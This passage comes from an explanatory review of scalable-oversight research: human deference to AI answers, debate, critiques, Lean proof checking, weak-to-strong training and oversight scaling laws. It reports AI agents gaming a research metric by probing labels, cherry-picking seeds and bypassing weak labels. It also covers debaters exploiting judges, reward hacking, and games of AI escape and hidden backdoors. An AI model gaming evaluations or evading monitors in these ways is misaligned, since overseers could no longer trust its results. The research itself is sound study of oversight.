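In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

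The main study gave people much more time and access to the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, a participant:

1. gave a probability for each answer;
2. read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. gave new probabilities;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots;
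5. gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options. The results were:

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with its answer and web research | 74% |
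| People with its answer, web research and guidance | 73% |
| Ten people with web research only | 73% |

The small differences between the groups of people could easily be chance, but the spread of scores within each group is more informative. Someone who accepted every answer would get 36 of the 48 questions right, or 75%. Most of the people who saw the model's answers scored fairly close to that, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points. Among the ten who worked without AI, the standard deviation was 12 points. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

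After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. Confirmation bias overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence that it isn't. In their written explanations, participants often treated the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

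Evaluators can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But confidence should drop to zero for the wrong answers that the search exposes, so average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. In the study it rose, so people must have given too much weight to what they found or didn't find. However, the model was wrong on only 12 questions, and misleading web pages about a few of them could explain part of the rise.

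The guidance was mediocre. Experts judged only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, and only 55% of those it marked high priority. In the first of two waves, participants with guidance did slightly worse than those without it. In the second wave, the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and the difference disappeared, but this wave was also smaller and differed in other ways.

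Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and "say little" about scalable oversight in general. The questions had only two possible answers, some participants may have put in little effort, and the bias may be weaker in experts or on work that is easier to check. The model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably write better guidance. It would also make fewer mistakes, though people might find them harder to spot.

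### How good an overseer has to be to beat deference

Participants in the main study went from barely better than guessing to about 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that oversight succeeded, so researchers should compare every aid with this deference baseline. Recchia and colleagues also recommend a comparison with "open consultancy", in which people read a model's case for its own answer before deciding for themselves. In the main study, the participants without guidance, who scored 74%, served as this comparison.

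The deference baseline is hard to beat when the model is good. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of its right answers that the overseer wrongly rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that she catches. On questions with two possible answers, her accuracy is

$$m(1-f) + (1-m)\,c$$

This is higher than *m* only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

To do better than accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, an overseer has to catch errors at more than three times the rate at which she rejects right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, she has to catch them at more than 19 times that rate. An overseer who rejects 5% of right answers would therefore have to catch more than 15% of the errors in the first case and more than 95% in the second. If the model is right 99% of the time, that same overseer can't do better than accepting every answer,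 even if she catches every error.

Even an overseer who scores below the baseline can be useful if developers recheck the answers she rejects. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and gets 950 right. She rejects 5% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones. If her verdict were final, accuracy would fall from 95% to about 93%. But the 78 or so answers she rejects include 30 of the 50 errors, and a specialist could review those 78 much faster than all 1,000. Studies should therefore report people's accuracy on the model's right and wrong answers separately, as well as overall.

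Many experiments on scalable oversight also lack the baseline. They often compare a method with a single adviser whom the researchers assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Accepting all of that adviser's recommendations gives 50% accuracy, which is much easier to beat. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had done better than people who simply consulted a leading model about its best answer.

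Evidence from outside AI safety supports the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

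### Critiques and suggested labels

A critique shows the evaluator where to look, which helps most when she could recognize a mistake but might not find it, for example in a long program. In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better overall than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off in designing critics between finding more real problems and inventing fewer false ones.

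The harm from a critic's invented problems depends on whether the evaluator can check them. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic reports a problem in 16 of the buggy programs and 24 of the sound ones. An evaluator who believes every critique judges 72 programs correctly (16 buggy and 56 sound), fewer than the 80 she would get by approving everything. If she can test each reported problem and always reaches the right verdict, she judges 96 correctly. In a field where she can't test the claims, the critic gives her another opinion that she has to decide whether to trust.

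A suggested label gives her even less to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labeled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who got suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but didn't work faster. The researchers used the labels made with suggestions as an answer key for testing models. Scores for some labels were up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with a key from unaided people. Much of that apparent improvement came from the model's influence on the key.

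### Dividing the cases between people and AI

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did beat the deference baseline by having people judge only the cases where the AI was unsure. They took 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. More careful annotators had supplied the answer key. An AI judge searched the web, collected quotations, and judged each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it.

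The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time. Individual annotators, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the annotators' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the annotators' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

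This is a form of learning to defer in which the AI's confidence determines who judges each case. It works only if the AI makes more errors when its confidence is low, and if people don't find the same cases equally hard. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

The method also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI judge made about 236 errors. By the published figures, about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, which no annotator checked under this arrangement. If a model is confidently wrong because many websites repeat an outdated fact, dividing the cases by confidence means that people who might catch the error never see it.

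Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the cases that went to annotators. Four of the results show the pattern:

| What annotators saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |
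| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people agree with it more, whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses largely canceled out. Quotations from websites helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, possibly because it had still found the right pages. Annotators who saw two opposing reports may have ignored them because this version had twice as much text as any other.

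When annotators had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Part of this gain probably came from practice, because the researchers had let people from earlier rounds take part and compared them with annotators from the first round. In a later round, unaided annotators were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, up from 75.1%. Dividing the cases between these annotators and the AI gave 90.3% accuracy, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing annotators the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than unaided annotators.

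Even with assistance, annotators who judged every sentence didn't match the AI. At first, they mostly lacked skill at checking facts, since they had access to the same web as the AI. Practice improved their accuracy by more than seven points, which suggests that developers should try training annotators before building an assistant for them. Developers who do build one have to test it again as the annotators improve.

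### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. They reasoned that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an honest debater should have an advantage even when the judge knows less than both debaters. If developers reward the winner, the models should learn to argue honestly.

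Early experiments gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges who couldn't see the text did better with a debate than with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the 2023 study to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point to that evidence.

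*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, citing scientific sources, and judges could ask questions. Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser assigned a side at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

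The single adviser was persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. When it argued for the truth, 75% of judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer, and when it argued for a falsehood, 51% of judges who had started out right gave up the right answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of all their sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of their debates.

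In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew will probably also misjudge a claim about how the US government treated them in the 1970s. Each judge read one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

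Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Random guessing would give 50%, so the debates did more to weaken false beliefs than to establish true ones. Combining these judges with those who read debates before a group discussion gives a final accuracy of 61%, which is still low. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so developers could give those verdicts more weight.

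Pooling judgments helped more than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In face-to-face groups, which were not part of the online study, participants discussed the debate under a neutral coordinator, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

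Whether debate helps seems to depend on what the judge lacks:

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | What they could consult | Effect of hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, smaller study | Specialist knowledge | The model only | No clear overall gain, but better when the model was wrong |
| Jain and colleagues | Skill at checking facts | The web | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | The scientific sources, and often an open mind | The debaters | +7 points |
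| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | Nothing beyond the debate | +16 points |

The gains were largest where the debaters supplied information the judges couldn't get otherwise. None of these experiments tested whether debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill, as when a judge has all the evidence but can't follow a long technical argument. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple in this respect. They also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

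In their study, people who read debates did far worse than the deference baseline, which is copying an AI model's answer. The researchers asked several models, all weaker than the debater on standard benchmarks, to judge the same pairs of statements, and five commercial ones were right about 85% to 93% of the time without any debate. Debate's advocates, however, designed it for models that might lie, and nobody should defer to those. The experiments imitate a lying model by assigning one debater the false side, so they can't measure how often a real model would lie.

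Results are less encouraging for AI judges, which might be used instead of people to save money. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, made no significant difference to four other commercial models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same paper describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the overseen system got stronger.

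Developers have also begun to train models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces the annotators, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues call their result the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

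### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes approve an argument without following it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out a theorem and every step of its proof. A program then checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, earlier steps, and results already in the library, and it rejects any step that doesn't, however persuasive the writing is.

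Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes a case from July 2026 in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). In an ordinary group with *n* elements, combining *n* copies of any element gives the neutral element. About 60 years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, which generalize groups in algebraic geometry. OpenAI's model Sol found a counterexample of order 4, and a contact sent Buzzard a 12-page explanation.

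Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a version in Lean. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long, which Anthropic's model Fable had written. He first looked through the file to make sure it contained only mathematics, since Lean code can also run commands on the reader's computer. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm three things:

- The theorem's statement used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose definitions he trusts.
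- The statement said that a counterexample exists.
- The proof compiled, meaning that Lean accepted every step.

He writes that he knew at that point the counterexample was right. He had good reason not to rely on reading, because around the same time he had read an AI-written summary of a related theory and missed a false claim in it. Another AI system, which was translating the summary into Lean, found the false claim and gave a counterexample to it.

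A person still has to check the statement, because Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. That can differ from what people meant in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is true for Lean's natural numbers but false as most people would read it. A statement can also include an extra assumption that makes the theorem much easier to prove, or use a new definition with a familiar name, which is why Buzzard checked that every concept came from the library.

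With Lean, the overseer therefore has to understand only the question and its definitions, not the whole argument. In the Grothendieck case, the overseer could read a short statement instead of 12 pages of reasoning, but still had to know what a group scheme is. A non-specialist could have confirmed that the file compiled, but not that it answered Grothendieck's question.

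## Training on partial or weaker supervision

An overseer who can't tell whether one answer is right may still know that another is wrong. Her judgments may also be right often enough to show a more capable model what she is looking for. Methods that train on such judgments try to use what the overseer does know, without closing the knowledge gap.

### Ruling out one answer

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this kind of knowledge to measure a model's accuracy. The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developers pick a specialist at random and ask her whether the option in her field is the answer. If she says yes, they have the right answer, and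 if she says no, they can rule out that option. Because they pick the specialist at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Suppose there are *K* options and the model's accuracy is *A*. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, so the chance that its choice is the ruled-out one is 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option, then

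$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = 1 - (K-1)\,q$$

A model that picks the ruled-out option on 10% of four-option questions is therefore 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70% accurate. Yin and colleagues multiply the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option by *K* − 1, then subtract *K* − 2. With four options, this gives 3 × 0.90 − 2, which is also 70%.

An exclusion contains less information than a right answer, so developers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions to match the precision of one right answer, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about four for a model that is 70% accurate on four-option questions, but 71 for a model that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options. The method also measures accuracy over a whole set of questions but doesn't identify every wrong answer. With four options, one exclusion per question exposes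 only about a third of the errors.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard benchmarks with small OpenAI models. The combined estimates in the table use both right answers and a larger number of exclusions. The figures after ± are standard deviations:

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy by the full answer key | Estimate from 300 exclusions | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
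| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (120 exclusions) | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |

The estimates are close to the true values on average, but those from exclusions alone are too imprecise to compare two similar models. On a set of 496 company reports from 16 industries, the standard deviation was 16 points, nearly as large as the model's accuracy. No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the exclusions from existing answer keys, so the exclusions were all correct and evenly distributed.

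They also used exclusions to score attempts in two programs that searched for better ways to organize a language model's work on a task, such as drafting several answers and choosing among them. On three benchmarks, the resulting systems beat ones that people had designed by hand. For one program, scoring by estimated accuracy instead of by the share of exclusions avoided lowered the final result on GPQA from 47.2% to 42.4% and raised it on medical abstracts from 61.6% to 67.8%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger variance of the estimate. But the formula for estimated accuracy stretches every score by the same factor, so it can't change which attempt scores best on a given set of labels. Randomness in the search seems a likelier explanation. If so, a five-point difference between two systems is only weak evidence that one is better.

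### When exclusions are uneven or outdated

The formula assumes that the ruled-out option is as tempting as the other wrong ones. The estimate can be far off if specialists choose which option to rule out. If a model is 70% accurate on four-option questions and specialists prefer to rule out obviously wrong options, the ruled-out option might match the model's wrong answers 10% of the time instead of a third of the time. Then *q* is 3% and the estimate rises to 91%. If specialists prefer tempting options and the match rate is 60%, the estimate falls to 46%.

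Picking the specialist at random prevents this only if she always answers. If specialists skip the options they find hard to judge, most of the remaining exclusions will be easy ones, and the estimate will probably be too high.

Outdated knowledge causes a larger error than it would in an ordinary answer key. A specialist who learned the older painkiller limit would rule out the current one, and a model that gives the current limit would then appear to have picked a wrong answer. The formula multiplies each such case by *K* − 1. If 5% of exclusions rule out the right answer and the rest are even, the estimates are:

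| True accuracy | Estimate with 4 options | Estimate with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 40% |
| 95% | 81% | 52% |
| 100% | 85% | 55% |

If 5% of an ordinary answer key were outdated, a perfect model would still score 95%. A model that shares the specialists' outdated belief avoids the penalty because it never picks the current limit. Yin and colleagues mention existing methods for biased or noisy exclusions but don't test them. To correct the estimate, developers would need to know how often specialists are wrong, and they could find out by including some questions whose current answers they have checked.

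The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be turned into a choice from such a list. When a large software product fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Exclusions require a specialist who is reliable about one option. Another approach accepts labels that are often wrong and relies on the trained model to look past the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer:

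1. They trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to measure the best it could do.

The result is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

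If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one.

Training a strong model on partial or weaker supervision can work because the model may already be able to do the task. If it can tell correct code from incorrect code, even imperfect labels may be enough to show it that the developers want correct code.

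Strong models from the GPT-4 family nearly always outperformed the weak models that labeled their training data, but the PGR varied widely by task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Often above 0.5 for the largest models | Rewarding confident disagreement with the labels: from 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest labeler |
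| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to above 0.4, lower for wide gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | More training on the text of the replies: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

The ChatGPT task had the worst results, and it matters most for RLHF because it is the task a reward model performs. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models far beyond human ability.

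### Why systematic errors are the main worry

Training rewards the strong model for matching the labels even where they are wrong, as in ARC's diamond example. Random mistakes have no simple pattern to learn, but if the labeler always applies an outdated guideline, the strong model can learn to apply it too.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of such imitation. When the strong model was much more capable than the weak one, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the weak model's mistakes, even before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Larger strong models copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes than smaller ones did.

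That result may not carry over to human overseers, for a reason the researchers themselves give. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they become good at predicting what people will say, but they get no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A strong model has probably read the older painkiller limit thousands of times, often stated confidently in medical writing, and can easily learn to repeat it.

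A weak model also makes most of its mistakes on difficult questions, whereas a person with outdated knowledge makes them on questions whose answers have changed, which may be very easy and which she may answer with complete confidence. Burns and colleagues point out another difficulty, that knowledge no human has written down may be harder to draw out of a model. The experiments leave this out because people have already written down the answers to most of the test questions.

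Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the worry about systematic errors a mathematical form. They study a simple kind of model whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. In the clearest case, the weak model's squared error splits into a part that the strong model can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out. The strong model also has some error that would remain even with perfect labels. Subtracting the strong model's total error from the weak model's gives

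$$\text{improvement} = \text{filtered error} - \text{error that perfect labels would leave}$$

In one of their examples, a strong model trained on labels from weak models with an average squared error of 5 has an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether it can represent the larger part of the weak models' error. The strong model can therefore be better or worse than its labelers, even when their accuracy is the same.

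Developers can't tell these cases apart by looking at the labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the weak models give the same answers but the correct answers differ. The strong model does better than the weak model it learned from in one situation and worse in the other. Comparing several weak models doesn't solve this, since their disagreements reveal only the errors they don't share. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish the two situations. The number needed to choose among weak models depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on the complexity of the strong model.

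*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different theoretical model. If the weak labels are biased, training on more of them doesn't bring the strong model to the truth, and neither do the refinement methods. The paper proposes an alternative with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

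Much of the work since 2023 tries to avoid training on wrong labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model predict whether it can answer each question correctly. The model then trains on its own answer when it predicts that it can, and on the weak label otherwise. If the model has already learned the current painkiller limit, this would keep it from training on an annotator's outdated one. But Elbadry and colleagues found that models can be as confident about outdated facts as about current ones, and a model with this problem would train on its own outdated answer even when the annotator was right.

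Removing doubtful labels can also make the training questions too easy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that discarding wrong labels lowers the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the strong model worse at hard ones. Its method improves both labels and questions, and reached a PGR of up to 1 with some models on mathematics.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge each label by the weak model's internal activity. They train a small network on questions with known answers to recognize when the weak model is right, then use it to select labels on new questions:

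| Strong model (weak model), task | Weak model | Strong model before training | After unfiltered weak labels | After filtered weak labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B (OLMo2-1B), general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B (Qwen3-0.6B), general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (Qwen3-1.7B), mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

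Filtered labels worked almost as well as correct ones. The table also shows a weakness of the PGR, which would be 0.81 for OLMo2-13B before any training because that model was already so far ahead of the weak one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained strong model. By that measure, unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible gain for OLMo2-13B and filtered labels 96%. In mathematics, unfiltered labels from a model that solves 4% of the test problems gave most of the gain that correct labels did, so much of that gain probably doesn't depend on the labels being right.

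The filter needs questions with reliable answers, though these questions can come from a different test of the same kind. It worked less well when the researchers trained it on one type of task, such as multiple-choice questions, and used it on another, such as chess puzzles. Developers also can't apply it to a human annotator, whose internal activity they can't read.

A strong model can learn how much to rely on each of several weak models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests this on data unlike the weak models' training data. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the best weak model without being told which it was. The same approach might help with annotators whose knowledge dates from different years, but by Li and Cai's argument, it couldn't correct a belief that all the annotators share.

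Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, a strong model gained more from a weak model's supervision when the two made different mistakes. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If the trend continues, developers who use each generation of models to supervise the next will benefit less from doing so, and the models will share more blind spots. People may be useful supervisors for longer because they make different mistakes, at least where models haven't picked up the same mistakes from human text.

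### Replacing the labels

A weak overseer can also provide critiques instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques the strong model's answers. A critique only has to suggest a useful improvement, so the critic doesn't need to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right. The method keeps the better critiques and trains the strong model to answer as it would after reading them. This improved results on instruction following and GPQA. The quality of the critiques was decisive, so a confident critique calling for the older painkiller limit could still do harm.

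*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model on labels the model generates itself, without any from an overseer. Unlike most of this research, it compares the results with training on real human labels. The method clearly outperformed human labels on guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, a task where models are far better than people. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about the same as a version trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The method avoids annotators' mistakes but keeps the model's own, including any outdated facts.

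### When AI agents worked on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) has the highest reported PGR on human preferences between chatbot replies. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods and ran experiments in parallel for five days, reaching 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The weak and strong models were both small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

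One of the agents' methods trained the strong model partly on whether its preferences were consistent, which can be checked without correct labels. If the model prefers reply A when A comes first, it should still prefer A when A comes second.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was only half a point, which could be chance. They think they may not have drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

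The PGR of 0.97 is also weaker evidence about human oversight because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so correct answers helped them choose these methods. Developers wouldn't have those answers for a model that knows more than any available expert. Some agents also cheated by changing one prediction at a time to discover the correct label from the change in score, or by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score highest. In the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of this cheating, and they recommend testing methods found this way on entirely new datasets.

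### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Weak-to-strong experiments usually test an ordinary model that has no reason to resist. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead told one AI model to defeat oversight and another to prevent it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, which predicts the overseer's chance of winning as

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

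where *E<sub>G</sub>* is the overseer's rating at the game and *E<sub>H</sub>* its opponent's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. From the fitted lines they estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points more capable in general:

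| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among six players through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Oversight generally succeeded less often as the gap widened, but the effect of ability on each side's skill differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did. More of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked, though they were no better hidden.

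These estimates already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer is rated 400 points higher than an equally capable opponent. Against a system 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52%. If the overseer has no such advantage, going from one step to two lowers the chance from 9% to 6%.

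The percentages depend on strong assumptions. The calculation treats the steps as independent, assumes the fitted lines continue without leveling off, and assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once oversight of it succeeds. The games are simplified, and models instructed to deceive may behave differently from models that learned to deceive in training. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect whether people like a model's style.

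A single rating for ability also can't represent outdated knowledge, which even a highly rated overseer may have.

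## Teaching overseers and testing what they understand

Critiques, debates and training on weak labels work around an overseer's ignorance. Teaching overseers would reduce that ignorance, but it is getting harder because AI systems produce work faster than people can read it, and people who hand a task to AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

### More code than people can review

Programmers at AI companies already have this problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity is the problem for a reviewer. A reviewer who could just keep up with a colleague's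 code in 2024 can now read only about one line in eight if his output has grown eightfold.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for the same trend in public code. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organizations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Over that time, the median regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines of code per quarter to about 17,700. The table shows the share of accepted changes that a person other than the author had formally reviewed:

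| Type of change | March 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
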